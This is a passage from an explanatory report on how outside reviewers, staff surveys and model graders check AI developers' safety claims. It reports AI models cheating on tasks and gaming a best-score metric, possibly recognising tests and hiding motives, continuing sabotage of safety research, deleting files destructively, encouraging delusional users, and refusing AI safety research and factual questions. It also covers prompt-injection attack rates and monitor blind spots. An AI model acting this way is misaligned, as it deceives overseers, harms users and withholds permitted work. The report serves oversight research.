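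METR tried to guard against false answers by interviewing Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's responses, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with what Anthropic had said, though one volunteer's account is limited evidence about a whole company. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into successive models.

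Anthropic made substantial changes in response to the review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had rewritten sections. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but still thought Anthropic was overconfident about its alignment tests, since the model might have learned to recognise a test or hide a motive without writing anything down.

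METR began its review of the Opus 4.6 report on February 11, 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. It had access to the five passages Anthropic redacted from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged all five redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them.

METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It rated 15 claims and agreed or mostly agreed with 14, but it found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight. Someone who read only the overall verdict would miss those problems. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a new model.

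METR did not accept the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It suspected that the model could tell the artificial scenarios from real work, and it knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. For example, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5. METR warned that these numbers are not directly comparable because it had used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating for the two models.

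METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence that the model could not do serious damage on its own. The company relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff, which METR did not think would reliably detect dangerous new abilities.

Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In the private correspondence, it also told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

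Anthropic revised the report again in response to METR's comments, and the revision removed two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed. In May, METR (2026) also published its reviews of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on the danger that models could automate AI research.

The terms of METR's Opus 4.6 review allowed Anthropic to block its publication. Anthropic did not do so, and the only redaction was a minor point that METR reworded to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. METR was also free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never appeared. Even so, a veto can influence a reviewer even if the developer never uses it. METR says it wants future agreements to let developers redact sensitive information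 but not block a review.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models to allow the tests. Neither company examined the other's confidential records, so they were rerunning and extending tests rather than reviewing a full argument.

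*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. Anthropic used a version of Claude to play users in long, invented conversations with four OpenAI models and two of its own. Another Claude model scored the results, usually with no indication of which model had produced them. Each average score covered about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

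The Anthropic researchers found no model "egregiously misaligned", but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with harmful requests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks and making drugs. A direct request from the simulated user was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In some conversations, models ended up encouraging people who appeared delusional.

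Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its rival look bad, yet it reported that o3 was often as good as or better than its own best models. That makes the result more credible than a finding in its own favour would have been. The summary says that o3 and o4-mini were "overall" as well aligned as Anthropic's models or better, but the main text lists o4-mini among the models that did worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. Both statements could be true if "overall" gives enough weight to other measures, but people who read only the summary would get a more favourable impression of o4-mini than the main text gives.

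For its half, OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in tests of factual errors. On tests of scheming, in which a model might pursue a hidden aim, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the best results overall.

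OpenAI's results also show how easily an assessor can misjudge an unfamiliar model. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared to do worse than o3, but the two were about level once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. Another test replayed conversations people had written to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Claude did well on it, but OpenAI noted that Claude may have other weaknesses those conversations did not test.

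Both companies warned against precise comparisons, because each knew its own models better than the other's and Anthropic could not run tests that needed access to OpenAI's private reasoning text. The exercise also came too late to affect the release of any of the models. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results on its reasoning models resembled what it had found internally. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's private tests were sound, because readers have only its word for what those internal results were.

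### Government testers

Governments can test models without the developer's money. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They report that pre-release tests by the institute and CAISI have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Such testing can make a model safer even if the public never sees the results, but it gives readers of the system card little evidence to judge by.

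Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 includes one of the institute's findings. Anthropic wrote that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the institute's tests, and that it had observed significant improvements in the new model. METR objected that the improvement was not much evidence of anything without an explanation of its cause, but dropped the objection after Anthropic privately gave it one. A government body had identified the problem and a nonprofit had confirmed that a reasonable explanation for the improvement existed, but the public does not know what the explanation is.

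Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing, while governments set the standards and punish negligent auditors. They doubt that most governments could hire enough experts to do this work themselves or keep up with the technology, and they think it would be unwise to give one institution so much power over AI.

### Who chooses the assessor, the access and the time

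The main practical objection is that developers control the assessments meant to check them. Outside testing before release is mostly voluntary, so a developer can decide whom to invite, what to show them and how little time to give them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

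Apollo Research had even less time with the same model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses poor terms may get no access, and the developer can ask a less demanding one instead.

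Letting developers choose their auditor could undermine even competent auditing. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any one auditor would find 70 percent of the time. A single audit would miss it 30 percent of the time. If the developer commissions three audits and publishes only the most favourable, the chance that the published audit misses the flaw rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. This assumes the auditors' mistakes are independent. Auditors who use the same methods would tend to miss the same flaws, so the increase would be smaller.

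Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own methods, and if a company refused access without a good reason, they would draw unfavourable conclusions from the refusal, as financial auditors can. These rules would help only if audits were mandatory, because a company that dislikes the terms of a voluntary audit can decline it.

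### Whether assessors are independent

Outside assessors may depend on developers too much to criticise them freely. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". NPR reports that METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

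METR's reviews are some evidence that this has not silenced it. It published serious criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning and questioned whether the company's staff survey was reliable. But it has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about sabotage risk each time. This could be because the risk was very low, or because good relations made METR more inclined to give the company the benefit of the doubt. A second reviewer with the same access and no such ties could help show which explanation is right.

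Such reviewers are hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with AI companies during their careers. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit, Fathom, has campaigned for laws on independent verification.

Accounting's limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client would also be difficult to apply. In other fields, an auditor's independence often comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An AI auditor with five equally large clients and no other income would get 20 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work to stay below it.

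They also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, and that people wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a company it audits. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay for audits instead of the audited company. Insurers are a promising source of funding because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, so Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular one. They call for more research and want progress by the end of 2026.

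### Whether the tests are good enough

An independent assessor with plenty of time may still lack a good test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who led two of the studies of missing documentation described earlier, said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Systems made up of several agents are even harder to evaluate, because many more things can affect the result.

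Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test how they act when they think nobody is watching. Outside assessors face the same problem. If a model recognises that a scenario is artificial and behaves well, either the developer or the assessor could report the result accurately and still be wrong about the model.

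Evaluators reply that imperfect tests are still informative. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, said the test results are among the best available evidence about the safety of AI models. Mallen said there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they don't do so to pursue goals beyond that task.

Developers and outside assessors use much the same methods and have the same difficulty interpreting the results. The immaturity of the science is therefore a better reason to avoid confident conclusions than to reject outside assessors. An outsider can at least point out where a developer has claimed more than its tests support, as METR did when it questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests could detect a model that was hiding its goals.

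### What laws and pledges require

Existing laws do more to make developers disclose outside assessments than commission them. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to describe the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A developer can meet this requirement by reporting that nobody outside the company took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can seek civil penalties for violations.

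Much of a system card is about the risk of AI systems behaving in ways their developers did not intend. Brundage and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers this risk fully, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, cover it only partly.

The EU code also goes further on outside checks, because developers that sign it agree to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and complies is presumed to meet its obligations under the AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. The exception for developers that can't find an assessor could matter a great deal, because there are so few assessors.

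Kokotajlo wants the law to require third-party evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. NPR reports that no such laws exist, but Illinois has a law on the subject, SB 315.

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. NPR calls the partnership the field's first of this kind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools by companies. Like Arthur Andersen at Enron, Accenture therefore has other business with the company it assesses. Neither Anthropic nor Accenture addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release.

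On September 29, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at a meeting with President Trump. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The commitments are voluntary, so breaking them may damage a company's reputation but is not illegal.

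## Whether staff and the developer's own models judge fairly

The evidence behind a developer's risk judgement is sometimes a set of opinions. Developers ask their staff what a model could do in their jobs, and they use language models to read thousands of transcripts and flag bad behaviour. Both staff and models can judge wrongly, even if the developer reports every answer accurately.

Anthropic came to depend on staff opinion about AI research because its tests had become too easy. It used to give each model a set of automated research tasks, and a model that failed them was unlikely to speed up research much. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that the model beat the top human thresholds on all these tasks, although a note under the results makes an exception for one. Even with that exception, the tasks can no longer show that a large speed-up is unlikely.

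### The staff surveys

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff described earlier. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

Anthropic privately gave METR the wording of its staff survey, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* quotes parts of it. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety framework that calls for stronger protections, and Anthropic told staff in the introduction that their answers were "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that this framing led staff to understate what the model could do.

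The answer options were a bigger problem because the lowest, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered both a 40 percent chance and one close to zero. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any number.

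Anthropic followed up by direct message with the five people who had initially given a more worrying answer. It reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its risk report it wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and expected the company to correct the report.

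Anthropic may have been right about what the five people meant. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. If two of the other 11 people had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.

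Sixteen people are also too few to rule out substantial disagreement. Even if Anthropic had randomly picked the 15 people who answered, and all of them had chosen the lowest option straight away, as many as 18 percent of its research staff could have disagreed. METR also asked for a better description of what access participants had to the model and for how long, since people who have barely used a model can't easily judge what it could do with better tools.

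AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised the possibility of "groupthink and professional/social pressure" in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Staff whose company is about to release a model may find it awkward to be the one to object, especially when a colleague asks them by direct message.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic published these answers without following up, but said it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6.

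Publishing the original answers was an improvement because it lets readers decide how far to discount them. The answers also show how little these surveys can detect. Five of 16 people gave a worrying first answer about Opus 4.6, and at most five of 18 did so about Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a larger advance than its previous trend would predict. Either staff became stricter about what counts as a replacement, or the surveys were too small to detect the difference.

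### Estimates of how much AI speeds up work

According to gentic.news, Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The sample is much larger than 18, but people may find it hard to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that compared software developers' estimates of how much AI sped up their work with its measured effect. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers thought AI had made them roughly 20 percent faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. METR (2025) considered "people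 are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold for other ways of working or for later models.

The slowdown result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took the returning developers 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 percent slowdown, so neither result establishes a speed-up.

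METR believes AI was helping these developers more than those figures suggest. Some people declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their recorded times unreliable.

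Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated how useful AI was. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, their answers overstate how much a model accelerates research, and a conclusion that the risk is low would be more reliable than it looks. But the survey's wording and the follow-up messages could lead staff to understate the acceleration. The trial shows that people's impressions can be far from the measured result, but it doesn't show which of these biases is larger at Anthropic.

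People may also answer a different question from the one the developer cares about. Suppose a researcher without AI completes four useful analyses in a 40-hour week. With AI, she completes six in 30 hours and spends the other ten hours building ten dashboards, each of which would have taken 20 hours by hand. The same work would have taken her 260 hours without AI, so she could honestly say that AI made her 6.5 times as fast. But if each dashboard is worth a tenth of an analysis, the value of her week's work has risen from four analyses' worth to seven, or by 75 percent.

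METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that their work was 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked. METR suspects that participants in Anthropic's surveys were thinking of speed. It recommends asking about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work.

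Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical of technical workers.

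Anthropic doesn't take its staff's estimates at face value either. In the Mythos Preview card, it says doubling each person's productivity would fall far short of doubling the rate of progress, because research effort has diminishing returns. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, a much more modest claim than a fourfold increase in output.

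### How an automated behavioural audit works

Staff can read only a small share of what a model writes, so developers also use models to judge models. In an automated behavioural audit, a researcher writes a short brief, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake from its manager". One language model, the auditor, turns the brief into a scenario and plays the user. It may also invent emails, files and the results of commands. The auditor and the model under test can exchange messages for dozens of turns. A third model, the grader, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse. Researchers average the scores and usually read the worst transcripts themselves.

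Anthropic used this method when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025. An auditor can try thousands of situations that no employee would have time to act out, but each of the three roles can distort the result. If the auditor stops too early, it won't provoke the bad behaviour. If the scenario is unconvincing, the tested model may recognise it as a test. If the grader misreads the transcript, the published score will be wrong even if the transcript is accurate.

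Developers also use graders on ordinary test records. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities and had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, look for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. A researcher reviewed every transcript that the grader gave any score for underperformance or at least 3 out of 10 for general concern. This review would catch false alarms but not anything Sonnet 4.5 had missed, because nobody needed to read the transcripts it had passed.

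### What a grader's mistakes do to the reported rate

Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, and the grader catches 90 percent of the bad ones but wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones. It would flag 9 bad transcripts and about 20 good ones. A developer that published the share of flagged transcripts would report about 2.9 percent, almost three times the true rate of 1 percent. If a person checked every flag and rejected the false ones, the developer would report 0.9 percent, slightly below the true rate.

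The same grader would also make it hard to see whether a new model had improved:

| Truly bad | Real ones caught | Good ones flagged | Total flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 2.0% |
| 5 of 1,000 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 24.4 | 2.4% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 | 19.8 | 28.8 | 2.9% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 18 | 19.6 | 37.6 | 3.8% |

Halving the true rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would reduce the number of flags by only 15 percent. A perfectly behaved model would still have a reported rate of 2 percent.

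Readers can undo the distortion if the developer publishes the grader's error rates. The reported rate is made up of the bad transcripts that the grader catches and the good ones that it wrongly flags:

reported rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.02 × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for a reported rate of 2.88 percent gives a true rate of 1 percent. But this estimate depends heavily on how often the grader flags good transcripts by mistake. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of them instead of 2, the same reported rate implies a true rate of about 2.1 percent. A developer that doesn't know its grader's false-flag rate to within a percentage point therefore can't tell whether the true rate is 1 percent or about 2 percent.

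OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra must make false flags far less often than the grader in this example. It flagged only 34 of Astra's 54,218 simulated tasks, so even if every flag was wrong, it wrongly flagged fewer than one good task in 1,000. But when flags are this rare, even a tiny error rate can change the comparison between models. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.03 percent of each model's tasks, about 16 of Astra's 34 flags and 16 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 would be false. Astra's real rate would then be 68 percent lower than Sol's, rather than the 53 percent OpenAI reported. If Astra's misbehaviour was harder for the monitor to detect than Sol's, missed cases could make the real improvement smaller than reported.

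### Whether graders agree with people and favour their relatives

Correcting or replacing a grader can change the result of a comparison, as happened in OpenAI's jailbreak test of Claude and o3 and in the ratings of the AdaQE-CG model cards. Neither case gives a general error rate for graders.

An error rate that is the same for every model mostly makes differences between models harder to see, but a grader that is more lenient towards its own family would favour that family in comparisons. Suppose a developer uses one of its models to grade another of its models and a rival's, and both behave badly in 1 percent of transcripts. For the rival's model, the grader has the same error rates as in the example above, so it reports bad behaviour in 2.9 percent of transcripts. For the developer's model, it catches only 60 percent of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones,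 so it reports 1.6 percent. The rival's model would appear to behave badly almost twice as often as the developer's.

Hiding the models' names, as Anthropic usually did in the 2025 exercise, removes the simplest way for a grader to favour particular models, but the grader could still prefer answers that resemble its own. Two models with similar training might also share blind spots, so the grader could miss a fault in an answer it would have given itself. On many measures, Anthropic's grader rated o3 as highly as Anthropic's best models, or higher, which makes a strong bias towards Claude unlikely in that case but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

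Comparing a developer's new model with its previous one is less vulnerable to family bias, since both are related to the grader. But if the new model has learned to write in a style that the grader scores highly, its score can improve without any change in what it does.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Anthropic has also used its models to measure how much of its research they do. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

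Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that, for the index, Anthropic looks at records of its staff's work, including Slack messages, and rates the work on a six-point scale developed by Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, no person is involved. Anthropic reported that 26 percent of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

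The headline figure depends on where the raters draw the line between close direction and supervision. A researcher might give Claude a one-sentence request and then correct it 12 times, and people could reasonably disagree about who led. If 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and raters put 10 percent of the work at each of these levels in the other, a reported share of 26 percent would mean a true share of about 21 percent.

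The growth since February is harder to explain as a rating error. If half the work was already at AL3 in February, the raters can't have wrongly promoted more than 2 percent of that half, because the reported figure was no more than 1 percent. The same error rate could not have produced a rise to 26 percent. A change in the rating model or its instructions could have, and so could a change in how staff write about their work. Employees who have got used to Claude may say it did a task when they once would have said they did the task with its help.

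Anthropic checked some ratings of this kind against independent records in a study of its coding tool, Claude Code. A model read each session and labelled its purpose. The software's automatic logs showed code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code. It is harder to tell from logs who led a piece of research, but they could show how often a person stepped in, which would be a useful check on a label of AL4.

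Anthropic also relies on models to decide which of its agents' actions people should see. Mint reports that one monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases, or about one in 2,000, reach a human. The reviewers can tell whether those 50 cases deserved attention, but they can't tell from them how many of the rest did.

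Models also help choose the evidence in system cards. To illustrate Mythos Preview's weaknesses, Anthropic had Claude search internal reports of problems for examples and summarise them, and people then checked the examples. The check can show that the examples are real, but not that Claude picked the most revealing ones. Asking a model to criticise the whole draft of its own assessment would have a similar limit. An objection would be valuable if staff could verify it from the records, for example a claim that the draft left out a test. A lack of objections would prove little, since a model hiding something would have no reason to mention it.

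### What insiders notice that tests miss

The best defence of staff judgement is that people who work with a model every day see it fail in ways that tests don't measure. Anthropic relied mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's impressions from talking to employees and watching their work when it decided that Mythos Preview could not substitute for its researchers. It called this an informed decision but admitted that its basis was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others, because the model does very well on any task well defined enough to turn into a test.

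The examples in the card make this easier to believe. An employee asked the model for a technical tutorial, requested fact-checking twice and still found errors. The model also mistook a training run's target for its progress and announced that the run was complete. It gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's software interface behaved, and a single request to that interface then showed that its final answer was wrong. After finishing a piece of optimisation, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

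The model would have scored well for those 160 runs on a test that counted only the best measurement, but a colleague would see them as a reason not to trust it with research. However, the examples came from a search for failures, so they don't show how often the model works well. A human researcher's worst days might also look similar.

Later evidence suggests that Anthropic's insiders were judging the pace of research reasonably well. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI was speeding up research by a factor of at least 1.5. METR then investigated with extensive access to the company. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that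 AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

On this question, the developer's estimate was closer to METR's eventual finding than some well-informed outsiders' expectations. The comparison is loose because the estimates may not measure the same thing. METR's finding also draws on Anthropic's own information, much of which readers can't examine. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

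### Checks that would show whether they judge well

Developers could test their graders by having people mark the same transcripts without seeing the grader's scores or the name of the model. Developers should then publish the share of bad transcripts that the grader catches and the share of good ones that it wrongly flags. The overall rate of agreement would be a poor summary, because if 1 percent of transcripts are bad, a grader that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human marker 99 percent of the time.

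Estimating the first figure takes planning because missed cases are rare. In the earlier example, the grader passed 971 transcripts, and one of them was bad. A person who reread 100 of those at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding it. Adding transcripts that people already know are bad would be more efficient. If the grader caught 45 out of 50, its true catch rate on transcripts like those would be somewhere between about 78 and 97 percent. A second grader from another company could mark the same set. If the two disagreed mainly about one company's models, that would expose family bias.

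A developer that surveys its staff could publish the exact questions and answer options, how many people it invited and how long they had used the model. It should follow up on all the answers or a random sample, not only the worrying ones, and report the results from before and after the follow-up. METR got the wording of the Opus 4.6 survey only through a confidential review, although nothing in the passages METR quotes looks sensitive.

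Recording dissent would help readers most when a decision rests on one official's impressions. A card could state how many people disagreed with the conclusion, why, and whether anyone had changed their mind. Staff could answer anonymously, to reduce the pressure to agree with colleagues before a launch.

Developers could also check whether their staff's forecasts come true. The question about Opus 4.6 covered the next three months, so Anthropic could have gone back to the 16 participants in the summer and compared their answers with what the model was doing. If staff gave percentages each time, developers could begin to see after a few rounds whether events rated 10 percent likely happened about one time in ten, and whose judgement deserved more weight.

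## Whether accurate results support the published conclusions

A developer can draw conclusions that its results don't support, even if its staff judge fairly and every figure is correct. Many readers see only the conclusions. The 300-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a two-page executive summary, and the launch post covers alignment in one paragraph. Small changes in wording from the card to the summary to the post can add up.

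For example, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 would take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Mythos 5 took them more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to do more damage. The chapter describing the test calls this "an apparent regression", though only 1 to 2 percent of sessions were destructive, even in a test built to provoke such behaviour. The list of key findings reports "a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8". The executive summary says that the model "does sometimes still" act this way, which suggests that the problem had persisted rather than grown.

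Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". This fairly describes the overall results of Anthropic's automated audit. But the post's paragraph on alignment doesn't mention the exception, which someone deciding whether to give the model access to their files would want to know about.

### The CAISS analysis

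The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared this card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and summarised the results in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. CAISS's main complaint is that Anthropic disclosed three safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The regressions concern sabotage of safety research, attacks through hidden instructions, and conversations about self-harm. The complaint is stronger for some of these than for others.

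Simula writes that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The figures come from a UK AI Security Institute statement that Anthropic printed in the card. The institute gave each model a record in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging the research, and measured whether it carried on. Mythos 5 actively continued in 14 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for Mythos Preview and 1 percent for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When Mythos 5 started from scratch, it did not compromise the research at all. Simula's article omits this condition, which makes the model sound worse than the institute found.

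The complaint about the headline is still fair. The executive summary doesn't mention the result, and in the list of key findings Anthropic says only that Mythos 5 is "somewhat more vulnerable" than other recent Claude models to this kind of set-up. "Somewhat" is a mild word for a rise from 2 to 14 percent. Anthropic adds that it does not find the behaviour "fully novel or actively dangerous". The institute was uncertain what the result meant for real use but called the increase "noteworthy", because a model that starts behaving badly while working might continue to do so.

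The second regression concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. Anthropic's card gives these success rates for attackers, in percent, so lower is better:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 100 attempts | 4.8 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Coding, per attempt | 0.45 | 0.0 | 7.03 |
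| Computer use, per attempt | 0.82 | 0.43 | 7.14 |
| Web browsing, no safeguards | 29.7 | 5.9 | 31.5 |
| Web browsing, safeguards then in use | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Simula says that the model and its safeguards have become less effective at blocking these attacks. Four of the five rows support this if the comparison is with Mythos Preview, but only the last row does if it is with Opus 4.8, the model most customers could use.

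In the executive summary, Anthropic mentions the coding and computer-use results and singles out the record on the Gray Swan benchmark, but leaves out web browsing, where Mythos 5 did worst. The chapter also calls Fable 5 "our most robust generally-available model", although with the safeguards then in use, browser attacks succeeded 13 times as often on the underlying model as on Opus 4.8. Anthropic had built new safeguards that stopped every browser attack on Mythos 5 in the test. It planned to deploy them but had not yet done so when it published the card.

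The Gray Swan record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Claude models had already scored close to the best possible result for several releases, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

CAISS's complaint is weakest on self-harm, because the executive summary reports "some regressions" and says changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) largely dealt with them. In long conversations without that prompt, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54 percent of the time, against 70 percent for Mythos Preview. Each figure has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points, so chance could explain the gap, but Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall.

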